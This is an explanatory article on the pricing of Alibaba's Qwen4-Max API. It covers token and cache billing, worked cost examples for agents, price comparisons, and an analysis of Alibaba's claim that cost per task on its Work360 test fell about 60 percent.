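# Qwen4-Max API prices and the 60 percent fall in cost per task on Work360

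## How AI model use is billed, and what Alibaba announced

Qwen4-Max is the flagship of the Qwen family of large language models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. On 11 November 2026, Alibaba opened a preview to developers on its Token Plan, a subscription that charges for model use in credits, as TechNode reported in *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026). On 16 November, it made the model generally available through QwenCloud, its platform for selling access to Qwen models, at lower prices than the earlier Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba also said that the average cost per task on Work360, its own test of professional work, had fallen by about 60 percent. Cost per task here means the average model bill per attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The fall is 58 percent based on the yuan amounts in TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower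 API prices and a million-token context window* (2026), and 62 percent based on the dollar amounts that Stan reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026), which were $4.43 before and $1.67 after.

### Tokens, input and output

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, each often a short word or part of one. The Qwen team's guide, *Key Concepts*, gives the example of "tokenization", which the software splits into "token" and "ization". The guide's rule of thumb for the Qwen3 models is that one token covers three to four characters of English or 1.5 to 1.8 of Chinese, so a page of 3,500 English characters comes to about 1,000 tokens. Providers count the tokens a model takes in and produces, and quote prices per million.

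Alibaba charges different rates for input tokens, which the customer sends, and output tokens, which the model produces. Input includes instructions, documents and any earlier conversation. In Alibaba Cloud's price list, *Model inference pricing*, an output token from Qwen3.8-Max costs three times as much as an input token. One technical reason for the higher price is that the model has to run again for every output token, since each depends on those before it. The whole input is available when the request arrives, so the hardware can process many of its tokens at the same time.

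These are list prices, before promotions or negotiated discounts. Customers can pay much less. 钛媒体's *Qwen4-Max预览版已首发上线阿里Token Plan* (2026) reports that a limited-time offer during the preview let Token Plan subscribers try the new model for as little as a tenth of the usual charge.

Many models now reason at some length before they answer, and the customer pays for the reasoning as output because the model writes it token by token in the same reply, just as it writes the answer. Alibaba labels the output column for the Max models "Chain of thought + answer" on its price list. According to Alibaba Cloud's documentation, the reasoning and the answer come back to the developer in separate fields. An application can therefore show its users only the answer, but this doesn't reduce the charge. Some providers leave the full reasoning out of the reply. Anthropic's newer Claude models do so by default,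 and Docker, a software company whose agent tool can run on them, tells its users that they still pay for all of the reasoning.

How much a model reasons depends partly on a setting called reasoning effort. Qwen4-Max has levels named High and Xhigh, and *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, gives separate token savings for each. Some Qwen models also accept a hard limit on reasoning tokens. According to Qwen, a model that reaches the limit stops reasoning and answers at once. These settings can have a large effect on the bill. If a model spends 3,000 tokens on reasoning and 300 on its answer, the customer pays for 3,300 output tokens, eleven times the length of the visible answer. Two figures for cost per task are therefore hard to compare unless the effort setting is given for both.

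### Why agents use so much input

Output usually makes up most of the bill for a single short question, while input makes up most of it for agents. An agent is a model that works through a task by making many tool calls. A tool call is a structured text request for the software around the model to take some action, such as opening a file or running a program.

The model stores nothing between requests, so the software has to send the history each time. Suppose an agent has to find an error in a spreadsheet. The first request contains the agent's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the task. The model reasons briefly and replies with a call to open the file. The software opens the file and sends a second request containing everything in the first, the model's reply, and the contents of the spreadsheet. The model then replies with a call to recalculate one column. The third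 request contains everything in the second, plus that reply and the recalculated figures. This continues until the model returns an answer instead of a tool call.

Everything the model writes therefore becomes input for all later steps. This includes its reasoning, which can stay in the history during a series of tool calls in the format Qwen describes. The customer pays for a token once as output, at the higher rate, and again each time it is included as input. If every step adds about the same amount of text, total output grows in proportion to the number of steps, but total input grows roughly with the square of that number.

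Some runs are very long. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes one in which an earlier Qwen model made 1,158 tool calls in 35 hours while working to speed up a piece of low-level code. A run like that would be very expensive without some way of avoiding the repeated work.

### What a prompt cache stores

Prompt caching is the usual remedy. As a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate results that it uses to generate the reply. The results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two requests that begin with the same text produce the same results for that text. A provider can save these results from the first request and reuse them for the second. The cache stores only intermediate results, not finished replies, so the model still generates a new reply to each request, and the quality does not suffer.

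A cache hit is input that the provider has recently processed and stored. The provider can skip most of the computing that the text would otherwise need, so it costs less to serve, and part of that saving is passed on as a much lower price.

A request can reuse only the part of the cache that it matches without a break from the first token. Alibaba Cloud's *Context Cache*, the company's guide to the feature, illustrates this with letters: if the cache holds ABCD, a request that reads ABE may reuse AB, but a request that reads BCD can reuse nothing, although three of its letters are in the cache. This rule suits agents that only add to the end of their history. Many agents, though, also shorten or summarise old material to keep the history manageable, and after a change near the beginning, the cache can't be used for anything that follows. Switching to another model halfway through a task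 has the same effect, since Alibaba keeps a separate cache for each model.

Alibaba offers two modes of caching. Implicit caching is automatic, and storage is free. A hit typically costs 20 percent of the input price, but Alibaba does not guarantee one, even for two identical requests. In explicit caching, the developer marks the text to store and pays for a cache write, which saves the input so that later requests can reuse it. A write typically costs 125 percent of the input price and a hit 10 percent. The stored text expires after five minutes unless a hit renews it.

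Alibaba Cloud's *Explicit Cache Best Practices* points out that a single cache hit is enough to recover the surcharge on writing. Sending a text twice costs 1.35 times its normal price with explicit caching and 2 times without. These figures are based on Alibaba's general percentages, which Qwen4-Max's write and hit prices do not follow.

### The bill for a ten-step task

Every input token in a request is either uncached, a cache hit or a cache write, and the output comes on top. The model bill is the sum of four products:

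**bill = uncached input × input price + cache hits × hit price + cache writes × write price + output × output price**

In a hypothetical task, an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and the task itself. The model writes 500 tokens, including its reasoning, at each of ten steps. A tool returns 1,500 tokens after each of the first nine steps, so each request is 2,000 tokens longer than the last. With explicit caching, each request reads everything the previous request contained from the cache and writes only the new tokens to it.

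| Step | Input sent | Cache hits | Cache writes | Output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 3 | 14,000 | 12,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 28,000 | 26,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| All ten | 190,000 | 162,000 | 28,000 | 5,000 |

The agent sends 38 times as many tokens as it produces, although the text it has gathered by the last request totals only 28,000 tokens.

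Let the prices per million tokens be $10 for input, $30 for output, $12.50 for a cache write and $1 for a cache hit. They are far above Alibaba's real prices and serve only to keep the sums simple. Without caching, all the input is uncached:

- Input: 190,000 × $10 per million = $1.90
- Output: 5,000 × $30 per million = $0.15
- Total: $2.05

With caching, the uncached part drops to practically nothing:

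- Cache hits: 162,000 × $1 per million = $0.162
- Cache writes: 28,000 × $12.50 per million = $0.35
- Output: 5,000 × $30 per million = $0.15
- Total: $0.662, or about 66 cents

The second bill is 68 percent lower than the first. Both bills use the same model, list prices and number of tokens, so caching alone accounts for the difference, which is somewhat larger than the 60 percent drop Alibaba announced. Anyone comparing the cost per task of two models needs to know how much of each model's input came from the cache.

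The saving also depends on tools responding before the stored text expires. If the tool takes six minutes to return its result after step 5, the agent has to write all 20,000 tokens of its history to the cache again at step 6, for 25 cents. With the cache intact, that step's input would have cost about 4 cents, so the delay adds nearly a third to the bill for the whole task.

Cache hits make up a larger share of the bill on longer tasks. If the same agent runs for 100 steps, it sends 10.9 million tokens of input and produces 50,000 tokens of output. With caching, the bill comes to about $14.80, and hits make up 72 percent of it, compared with about a quarter in the ten-step version. For such an agent, the price of cache hits matters more than the input and output prices that usually come first in a price list. 杨 reports that Alibaba cut the hit price especially sharply for Qwen4-Max.

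The 60 percent figure may mean that the cost of AI work has fallen by more than half from one Qwen flagship to the next, but it is Alibaba's average on its own test and may be weak evidence of what a buyer pays for finished work.

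## The Qwen4-Max price list compared with Qwen3.8-Max

Alibaba's international list prices for Qwen4-Max are 25 percent lower than those for Qwen3.8-Max for input and output, and as much as 70 percent lower for cache hits. In Beijing, input and output prices are only 17 percent lower. The table gives both sets of prices per million tokens. Entries marked "est." are estimates, explained below.

| Charge | Qwen3.8-Max ($) | Qwen4-Max ($) | Cut | Qwen3.8-Max (yuan) | Qwen4-Max (yuan) | Cut |
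|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Input | 2.00 | 1.50 | 25% | 12 | 10 | 17% |
| Output | 6.00 | 4.50 | 25% | 36 | 30 | 17% |
| Cache hit, implicit | 0.25 | 0.075 | 70% | 1.50 (est.) | 0.50 | 67% |
| Cache hit, explicit | 0.17 | 0.075 | 56% | 1.02 (est.) | 0.50 | 51% |
| Cache write, five minutes | 2.50 | 1.875 | 25% | 15 | 12.50 (est.) | 17% |
| Cache write, one hour | – | 3.00 | – | – | 20 (est.) | – |

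The Beijing prices for input and output come from Alibaba Cloud's price list. The dollar prices for Qwen4-Max come from *Qwen4-Max launch* (2026), published by the software directory TrustList. ModelIndex.ai's *Qwen4 Max API Pricing & Speed* (2026) gives the same dollar prices, except for the one-hour write, which it doesn't list. The dollar prices for Qwen3.8-Max come from CometAPI, which resells access to AI models.

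Alibaba Cloud's list also quotes the international prices in yuan, where the input price drops 27 percent, from 14.988 to 10.938. In dollars, the cut is 25 percent, the figure in the headline of EconoTimes' *Qwen4-Max Pricing in Singapore Undercuts Qwen3.8-Max by 25%* (2026). The yuan cut is two points larger because Alibaba converted the older model's dollar prices at about 7.49 yuan to the dollar and the newer model's at about 7.29.

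### Two cuts to the price of a cache hit

The listings for Qwen4-Max give a single price for cache hits, $0.075 per million tokens, which is 5 percent of the input price. On Qwen3.8-Max, hits cost $0.25 with automatic, implicit caching, so the 70 percent cut applies to customers who relied on that. Developers who marked their text for explicit caching paid $0.17, so their price fell by 56 percent. A five-minute cache write costs the usual 125 percent of the input price, and a one-hour write costs 200 percent.

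The yuan price of a cache hit matters because Alibaba also gave its Work360 bills in yuan. For Qwen4-Max, 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* lists it as starting from 0.5 yuan. At the end of November, 凤凰网's *千问Qwen4-Max API提速至100+ tokens/s，价格不变* (2026) repeated the figure but called it a preferential price, so it may not be permanent. It is probably the ordinary rate, though, because it is 5 percent of the Beijing input price, the same share as in dollars.

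Alibaba shows the cache-hit price of Qwen3.8-Max in yuan only in its customer console, but the Work360 bills allow a good estimate. The average Qwen3.8-Max bill was 26.58 yuan according to 杨 and $4.43 in Stan's report, a ratio of six yuan to the dollar. The market rate was about seven, but the list prices for input, 12 yuan and $2, also have a ratio of six. The Qwen4-Max bills, 11.16 yuan and $1.67, have a ratio of about 6.7, which again matches the list prices, 10 yuan and $1.50.

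Alibaba therefore seems to have priced the same tokens twice, once from each list. If cache hits made up a fair share of those bills, as they do for most long agent tasks, the ratios would probably not be so neat unless the hit prices changed by the same ratios. That puts the old hit price in Beijing at 1.50 yuan for implicit caching and 1.02 yuan for explicit caching. The cost per task fell by 58 percent in yuan and 62 percent in dollars because Alibaba cut prices more abroad.

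### International prices have moved towards Beijing's

Qwen4-Max is the second release in a row to cut the international price. Qwen3.7-Max cost $2.50 for input and $7.50 for output, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, and the international price has since fallen by 40 percent. The Beijing price did not change between Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max.

| Model | International, input / output | Beijing, input / output | International price above Beijing's |
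|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.7-Max | $2.50 / $7.50 | 12 / 36 yuan | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | $2.00 / $6.00 | 12 / 36 yuan | 25% |
| Qwen4-Max | $1.50 / $4.50 | 10 / 30 yuan | 9% |

The last column uses the yuan prices that Alibaba Cloud quotes for both regions. Foreign customers used to pay a large premium, and much of their saving comes from its removal.

Some customers never paid the higher price, because Alibaba Cloud offers the Max models at the Beijing price in Virginia, Frankfurt, Tokyo and Hong Kong under a deployment scope called Global. The higher price applies in Singapore, and in Virginia to customers who choose the local scope. A company in Frankfurt that used Qwen3.8-Max under the Global scope therefore got the same 17 percent cut as a company in Beijing.

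Reports gave a cache-hit price of $0.25 for both Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max, but the first figure was for explicit caching and the second for implicit caching. Alibaba Cloud's page lists the company's usual cache ratios for Qwen3.7-Max, so an explicit hit cost a tenth of the input price, or $0.25, and an implicit hit cost $0.50. The price of an implicit hit has therefore fallen 85 percent in two releases, to $0.075 for Qwen4-Max, which is far more than any other price on the list.

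In Beijing, Qwen4-Max is still more expensive than Qwen3-Max, an earlier flagship. A September version of Alibaba Cloud's list included Qwen3-Max at 2.5 yuan for input and 10 for output on requests of up to 32,000 tokens. Qwen4-Max charges four times as much for that input and three times as much for the output. Qwen3-Max's most expensive tier, for requests above 128,000 tokens, cost 7 yuan for input and 28 for output, both below Qwen4-Max's prices. The recent cuts have therefore reversed only part of an earlier rise. Internationally, Qwen3-Max cost more than Qwen4-Max does for everything except input on short requests.

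### One tier up to a million tokens

Qwen3-Max had three price tiers, and the length of a request's input determined the tier for every token in the request. When an agent's history grew from 30,000 to 33,000 tokens, it crossed a boundary at 32,000, and the input price in Beijing rose from 2.5 to 4 yuan. The input was 10 percent longer but cost 76 percent more.

Qwen4-Max has a single price tier for inputs of up to a million tokens, so the price per token is the same for long and short requests. This makes agent bills easier to predict. Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.7-Max also had a single tier, so it does not help to explain the fall in cost per task.

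### Half price for batches, but not on top of caching

Alibaba also offers 50 percent off input and output for batch calls, in which a customer submits many requests together and collects the results later. The discount applies only to models that support batch calls, and customers can't combine it with the cache discount.

A job with a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens costs $1.95 at Qwen4-Max's international prices, or about $0.98 with the 50 percent batch discount. Without that discount, the job costs $1.24 if implicit cache hits make up half of the input and $0.81 if they make up 80 percent. Caching is cheaper than the batch discount when hits make up more than about 68 percent of the input.

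Batches suit work such as classifying thousands of separate documents. They don't suit agents well, because an agent can't send its next request until it has the reply to the last one. For the long tasks that Alibaba's announcement stressed, the cache discount usually matters more than the batch discount.

### Credits and temporary discounts

Many customers don't pay the list price. Those on the Token Plan pay a monthly fee for a stock of credits. In July, QwenCloud's *Token Plan* (2026) offered individuals three levels, with Standard providing four times the credits of Lite and Pro sixteen times. QwenCloud advertised the plan as around 40 percent cheaper than paying per token. If that holds for Qwen4-Max, a customer who switches to the plan and uses all the credits saves more than the 25 percent cut in the new model's input and output prices, though any unused credits reduce the saving.

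The preview of Qwen4-Max was cheaper still, at as little as a tenth of the normal rate. It was due to close on 25 November, according to TrustList, and Alibaba had retired it by 27 November, according to *Alibaba retires Qwen4-Max-Preview and switches the old ID to standard pricing* (Kowalski, 2026). Requests using the old preview ID still work, but Alibaba now deducts credits for them at the standard Qwen4-Max rate. A team that tested the model in mid-November and didn't change its settings could therefore use up to ten times as many credits for the same work. Kowalski advises customers to compare credits per task before and after the switch.

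Alibaba has used temporary discounts at other times. In June it lowered Qwen prices on Qoder, its coding platform, during American working hours, as Shen (2026) reported in *Alibaba slashes Qwen AI model price during US working hours*. CometAPI's guide to Qwen3.8-Max mentions a 50 percent promotion on Qwen3.7-Max, which would have cut its prices to $1.25 for input and $3.75 for output. A customer who moved from that promotion to Qwen4-Max at list prices would pay more per token for both input and output.

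Speed can also affect the price. ModelIndex.ai lists Qwen3.8-Max Prime at $4 and $12, twice the price of the ordinary model. Prime is the label Alibaba uses for a speed-optimised version of its video model, Wan. On 30 November Alibaba raised the output speed of Qwen4-Max to more than 100 tokens per second without changing the price, according to 凤凰网.

### Rivals and resellers

Alibaba made these cuts in a crowded market. *Alibaba unveils biggest Qwen model as DeepSeek deepens China's AI price war* (Wang, 2026) reports that Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max in August, as DeepSeek's low-cost V4-Flash was intensifying competition over the price of running advanced models. TrustList compares Qwen4-Max with an American model, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which was released a few days earlier at $7.50 per million output tokens. Qwen4-Max costs 40 percent less per output token.

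Such comparisons are rough because model families split text into tokens differently and some models reason at greater length than others.

Discounts on cache hits, which matter most to customers who run agents, also differ between models. Alibaba Cloud sells several competitors' models on its own platform, and its caching guide gives the price of an implicit hit for each as a share of the model's input price:

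| Model | Cache hit as a share of input price |
|---|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2% |
| Qwen4-Max | 5% |
| Step-5-Preview | 5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 10% |
| GLM-5.3 | 20–25%, depending on region |

The Qwen4-Max figure comes from its list prices. Qwen3.8-Max, at 12.5 percent, offered a slightly smaller discount than Kimi. Qwen4-Max is near the low end, although DeepSeek's discount is larger. Alibaba's small models are much cheaper than Qwen4-Max. In Beijing, Qwen3.8-Flash costs 0.8 yuan for input and 2.7 for output, less than a tenth of the Qwen4-Max prices. A buyer with simple tasks may therefore save more by choosing a smaller model than by waiting for the next Qwen4-Max price cut.

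Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the numbers that a model learns in training, on Qwen's Hugging Face page. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run that model, and may be able to sell access to it for less than Alibaba does, within the terms of what *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes as a custom licence. Alibaba has not published the weights of Qwen4-Max, so it does not face this kind of competition on the new model. 钛媒体 reports that Alibaba plans to release only the small and medium-sized models of the Qwen4 series.

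Resellers also offer Qwen4-Max, including OpenRouter and Vercel's AI Gateway (Schock, 2026, *Qwen4-Max*) and CometAPI, which charges $1.20 for input, a fifth below the list price. But resellers have to get the service from Alibaba, directly or through someone else. They can lower their prices by accepting a smaller margin or passing on a negotiated discount, but not by finding a cheaper way to run the model. If Alibaba raises its prices, customers who want to stay on Qwen4-Max will have no independent host to switch to.

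## Alibaba's case: the Work360 test

A lower price per token saves a customer money only if the model doesn't use more tokens for the same work. Qwen3.8-Max's input and output prices were 20 percent below those of Qwen3.7-Max, but *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the new model produced more tokens than its rivals, which raised its cost per task. The figures below come from the Intelligence Index, a composite benchmark that the firm Artificial Analysis runs.

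| Model | Intelligence Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kimi K3 | 60 | $0.86 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | $1.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57 | $2.03 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 57 | $0.40 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 47 | $0.54 |

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored two points more than Qwen3.8-Max and cost 24 percent less per task. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored one point less and cost about a third as much. Qwen3.8-Max cost twice as much per task as Qwen3.7-Max, although its list prices were 20 percent lower.

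A discount may explain part of that last gap. Qwen3.7-Max was sold at 50 percent off for a time, and if Artificial Analysis used the discounted price, the older model's cost at list prices would be about $1.08. The discount doesn't affect the comparison with Kimi K3.

The main argument for Alibaba's choice of measure is that customers want a finished analysis, program or presentation, and tokens are only the unit in which they pay for it. Cost per task depends on the list prices, how long the model reasons, how many steps it takes, how it splits text into tokens and how much of its input comes from the cache.

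One of Alibaba's demonstrations involved programming the machining of a car part. 杨 reports that Qwen4-Max cut the human time for each part from about 475 minutes to 24. A manufacturer would want to compare the hours saved with the model's cost for a whole part, which can't be worked out from the price per million tokens alone.

Testing two generations of one company's model on the same tasks also has an advantage. If Work360's tasks are longer than a typical customer's, both costs per task will be higher than that customer would pay, but the percentage fall may still be about right, provided Alibaba ran both models in the same way.

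### Tencent's 95 percent

Other companies have also started to advertise cost per task. 陈 (2026), in *写代码、做PPT，AI干活越来越省钱！多家科技大厂发布新模型，开始比拼任务成本*, describes it as a new focus of competition between AI developers. On 16 November, the day Qwen4-Max became generally available, Tencent released Hy4 flash, a lightweight model. Tencent said that in its internal tests a task cost 95 percent less than with the earlier Hy4. The tests included everyday office work such as making presentations, editing documents and repairing spreadsheets.

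The two companies made different comparisons. Hy4 flash has 224 billion parameters and uses 12 billion for each token, according to 每经网's *豆包工作上线“工作台”功能* (2026). It costs 0.5 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens, far less than Hy4, so much of Tencent's 95 percent saving probably comes from moving the work to a lighter and cheaper model. Alibaba compared two flagships with 2.4 trillion parameters each, which makes a large saving harder to achieve. Each company also chose its own tasks, so the two percentages don't show which model is the better buy.

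A fall of around 60 percent is broadly in line with the wider market. 陈 cites a September study by the research institute Epoch AI, which found that the cost of reaching a given level of AI ability had dropped by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023. At that rate, costs would have fallen by about 52 percent in the three and a half months between the launches of Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max. The comparison suggests only that Alibaba's claim is plausible, because Alibaba, unlike Epoch AI, did not hold ability constant.

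Cheaper tasks may not reduce a company's total spending. A manager at a technology company in Hangzhou told 陈 that firms use AI more as it becomes more capable, so their spending doesn't necessarily fall with the cost of each use. He cared more about whether AI made work more efficient and reduced manual and repetitive labour. His comments support looking at the cost of work, but they also suggest that the 60 percent fall doesn't predict how a company's AI budget will change.

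### What Work360 covers

The Qwen team developed Work360 to simulate and classify complex professional tasks. According to 杨, it has 26 domains, which are divided into 182 subfields and then into 721 specialties.

This breadth is useful for a claim about professional work in general, since a coding test would be a poor guide to the cost of legal or medical work. The test covers 721 specialties, but the number of tasks could be larger or smaller. The average cost also depends on how many tasks of each kind the test contains, because a long engineering job can cost many times as much as a short edit.

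杨 gives no example of a task, but the tasks seem to be long, judging by their cost. An average attempt with Qwen4-Max cost $1.67. Spent entirely on output tokens, the most expensive kind, that would have bought about 370,000 tokens, or several hundred pages of English. The real total is probably in the millions, because agents use so much cheap cached input. At Qwen4-Max's international prices, the 100-step agent from the earlier example, which sends 10.9 million tokens of input, would cost $1.42 with caching, slightly less than the average Work360 attempt. With Qwen3.8-Max, an average Work360 attempt cost about four times as much as an average task on the Intelligence Index.

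Alibaba's demonstrations also involved long jobs. 凤凰网 reports that in one, the model had 90 specialised tools for investment research and produced a spreadsheet and a presentation. In another, on a drug target for Alzheimer's disease, it made 454 tool calls. These jobs may resemble Work360 tasks, but neither 凤凰网 nor 杨 connects them with the test.

It is also unclear how Alibaba grades the work. A computer can check whether a program runs, but a person or another model has to judge the quality of a legal review or a slide deck. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes an automatic grader that Alibaba used for such work when training Qwen3.8-Max. It ran code, judged text and images against written criteria, and used agents to inspect the results. Alibaba may grade Work360 in a similar way, though 杨's account doesn't cover this.

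A score is hard to interpret without the grading rules. A score of 52.69 could mean that Qwen4-Max completed about 53 percent of the tasks acceptably, or that it earned 53 percent of the available marks on average and left most tasks partly unfinished. The second result would be much less useful to someone who needs complete work.

### Higher scores and lower bills

Qwen4-Max scored higher than Qwen3.8-Max on Work360 and cost less to run. The scores, token savings and costs in yuan in the table come from 杨. The costs in dollars come from 박 (2026), *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, a post on a Korean forum for AI developers that summarizes Alibaba's launch post in detail.

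| Measure | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Work360 score | 47.74 | 52.69 | +4.95 points |
| Cost per task, yuan | 26.58 | 11.16 | −58% |
| Cost per task, dollars | 4.43 | 1.67 | −62% |
| Work360 tokens, Xhigh effort | – | – | about −24% |
| Work360 tokens, High effort | – | – | about −35% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 tokens, Xhigh effort | – | – | about −48% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 tokens, High effort | – | – | about −49% |

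The score rose by about 10 percent while the cost per task fell by more than half. The higher score is important to Alibaba's case because a model can also cost less by giving up early or checking less of its work, which would normally lower its score. By Alibaba's own measure, the saving did not lower quality.

AlternativeTo's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max, its most advanced AI model* (2026) attributes the lower bills to a more efficient design that uses 71 billion parameters for each token instead of 95 billion. This reduces the computing Alibaba needs for each token, and so its own costs. Customers who pay by the token save money only if Alibaba lowers its prices or the model uses fewer tokens. TechNode attributes the fall in cost per task to both lower prices and lower token use.

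The token savings are harder to interpret than the bills because 杨 describes them as savings at equal performance, while 박 describes them only as a fall in tokens per task. The two could differ if, for example, Qwen4-Max needs 35 percent fewer tokens to match the old model's score but uses some of that saving to reach a higher score.

The effort settings add to the uncertainty. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists four reasoning settings for the older model: none, low, medium and xhigh, with xhigh as the default. Alibaba may have added a high setting later, or it may have compared Qwen4-Max at High with Qwen3.8-Max at Xhigh. In the second case, a customer who stays at Xhigh should expect a saving of about 24 percent, and would have to lower the setting to get 35 percent.

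Terminal-Bench tests how well agents complete tasks in a computer's command line. Outside researchers created it, but Alibaba reported these token savings. They are about twice as large as the Work360 saving at Xhigh, and nearly the same at both effort levels. 陈 gives a general explanation of how models can save tokens on programming. An agent uses tokens to analyse the request, write code, run tests and revise the code, so cutting unnecessary reasoning at each stage can save a lot. If the Terminal-Bench result holds for ordinary programming, software developers may save more tokens than other professional users.

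### How 58 percent became "over 60 percent"

The bills fell by 58 percent on Alibaba's yuan price list and by 62 percent on its dollar price list. The fall was larger in dollars because Alibaba cut its prices more abroad.

TechNode and 陈 used the yuan bills and reported a 58 percent fall. 박 used the dollar bills and reported 62 percent, a figure that also appears in Le Monde Informatique's *Alibaba lance Qwen4-Max, son nouveau modèle d’IA* (2026). AlternativeTo quoted the dollar bills but rounded the fall down to 60 percent. Techkoll's *Alibaba gör Qwen4-Max allmänt tillgänglig med lägre uppgiftskostnad och cyberspärrar* (2026) noted that the South China Morning Post also had 60 percent in its headline.

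The round figure of 60 percent probably came from Alibaba. 钛媒体 wrote that the average cost per task had fallen by "6成", or six-tenths, and so did 杨翔菲 (2026) in *阿里Qwen4正式发布 单任务平均费用大降6成*, a report for Shanghai Securities News. Their sentences are almost identical, which suggests that both drew on the same company announcement.

The cost per task fell by "over 60 percent" only in dollars. *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%* (一水, 2026) used that wording and also quoted the model's prices in dollars, so the figure may come from the dollar bills. The headline of 杨's article also has "over 60 percent", but the text gives the yuan bills and a fall of 58 percent. For a customer who pays Beijing prices, the headline overstates the fall by at least two percentage points.

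"About 60 percent" is a fair summary of both results. The difference between 58 and 62 percent is small compared with the uncertainty about how Alibaba ran the test.

### Missing details

杨's account of the launch doesn't list the tasks or give their number, and neither do the shorter reports from TechNode and 陈. Without the tasks, nobody outside Alibaba can repeat the test or judge whether it resembles their own work.

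None of the three gives the effort setting behind the two bills. If Alibaba ran both models at Xhigh, the fall in cost comes from the new model and its prices. If it ran Qwen3.8-Max at Xhigh and Qwen4-Max at High, part of the fall comes from the lower setting. That could still be a real saving, since the new model scored higher, but a customer who already ran the old model at a lower setting would save less.

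The share of input that came from the cache is also missing. Cache hits had the largest price cut, so a customer whose software gets fewer of them than Alibaba's did would save less.

The accounts don't name the agent software either, although it can greatly affect the result. *一次模型测评后，我开始重新理解WorkBuddy* (奇点研究社, 2026) describes a test in which Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller Qwen model, had to write a report on the phone industry and build a simple matching game. In a web chat window, the model made many factual errors and got stuck on the game. The testers then repeated both tasks with the same materials in WorkBuddy, an agent program with web search and file access. This time the model corrected many of the errors, fixed the fault in the game and checked that it worked.

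That was an informal test of two tasks, but the model stayed the same. Alibaba has its own agent software, QwenWork, and trained Qwen3.8-Max partly in it. If the company also used QwenWork for Work360, customers with other software could see different costs. And if it improved the software between August and November without rerunning the old model, some of the saving would come from the software.

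The accounts also omit how much the cost varied from task to task. Suppose Work360 had only ten tasks. With Qwen3.8-Max, nine cost $1 each and the tenth, a very long job, cost $35.30, for an average of $4.43. With Qwen4-Max, the nine still cost $1 each but the long job cost $7.70, for an average of $1.67. That is a drop of 62 percent, even though nine of the ten tasks were no cheaper. The real costs are unlikely to be so uneven, but long agent runs can cost far more than short ones. A median or a breakdown by domain would show how many kinds of work had become cheaper.

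## The case for caution: what cost per task leaves out

A buyer could object to cost per task as a measure even if Alibaba published every detail of Work360. The measure counts failed attempts the same as successful ones, and it leaves out the cost of human checking, the software around the model and mistakes that nobody catches. The 58 percent fall could therefore be accurate and still apply to only a small part of the cost of finished work.

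### Paying for failures

Customers pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, therefore divide the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds:

**cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate**

A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average to produce one correct answer, and one that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four. If a model never succeeds, its cost per success is infinite.

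Agents still fail often. *EverydayBench* (2026) tests agents on 77 tasks on the live web, and the best of 23 agent configurations passed 54.55 percent of them. At that rate, a success costs 1.8 times as much as an attempt.

As an illustration, if the Work360 scores reported by 杨 were success rates, Qwen3.8-Max would cost 55.7 yuan per success (26.58 yuan per attempt divided by 47.74 percent) and Qwen4-Max would cost 21.2 yuan (11.16 yuan divided by 52.69 percent). Cost per success would then have fallen by 62 percent, compared with 58 percent per attempt, so counting failures would help Alibaba's case. To cancel the saving, the success rate would have had to drop from 47.74 percent to about 20 percent.

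However, a score is not always a success rate. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the nine tests behind the Intelligence Index, which use several kinds of scoring. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, each task passes or fails. In GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long documents, an answer must meet every criterion to earn credit. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, produces an Elo rating, which ranks models by their results in head-to-head comparisons, so it is not a success rate.

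If Work360 gives partial marks, far fewer than half of the attempts may be usable. If one attempt in five is usable with either model, the cost per usable result falls from 132.90 yuan to 55.80, which is still a 58 percent fall. But a buyer who had budgeted 11.16 yuan for each finished task would pay five times as much.

A solution can pass a benchmark's tests and still be wrong. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that stricter checks rejected 17.7 percent of the median agent's passing solutions on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair. Removing those passes raises the agent's cost per success by about 22 percent.

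The formula also assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last, but for some tasks, trying again is useless. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software problems, and all eight failed on 100 of them. The models generally used more tokens on these problems than on the ones they all solved, probably because they failed to detect when to stop. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) avoid the assumption by dividing the total bill for all attempts by the number of successes. This gives the customer's actual spending per success without implying that more attempts would solve the remaining tasks.

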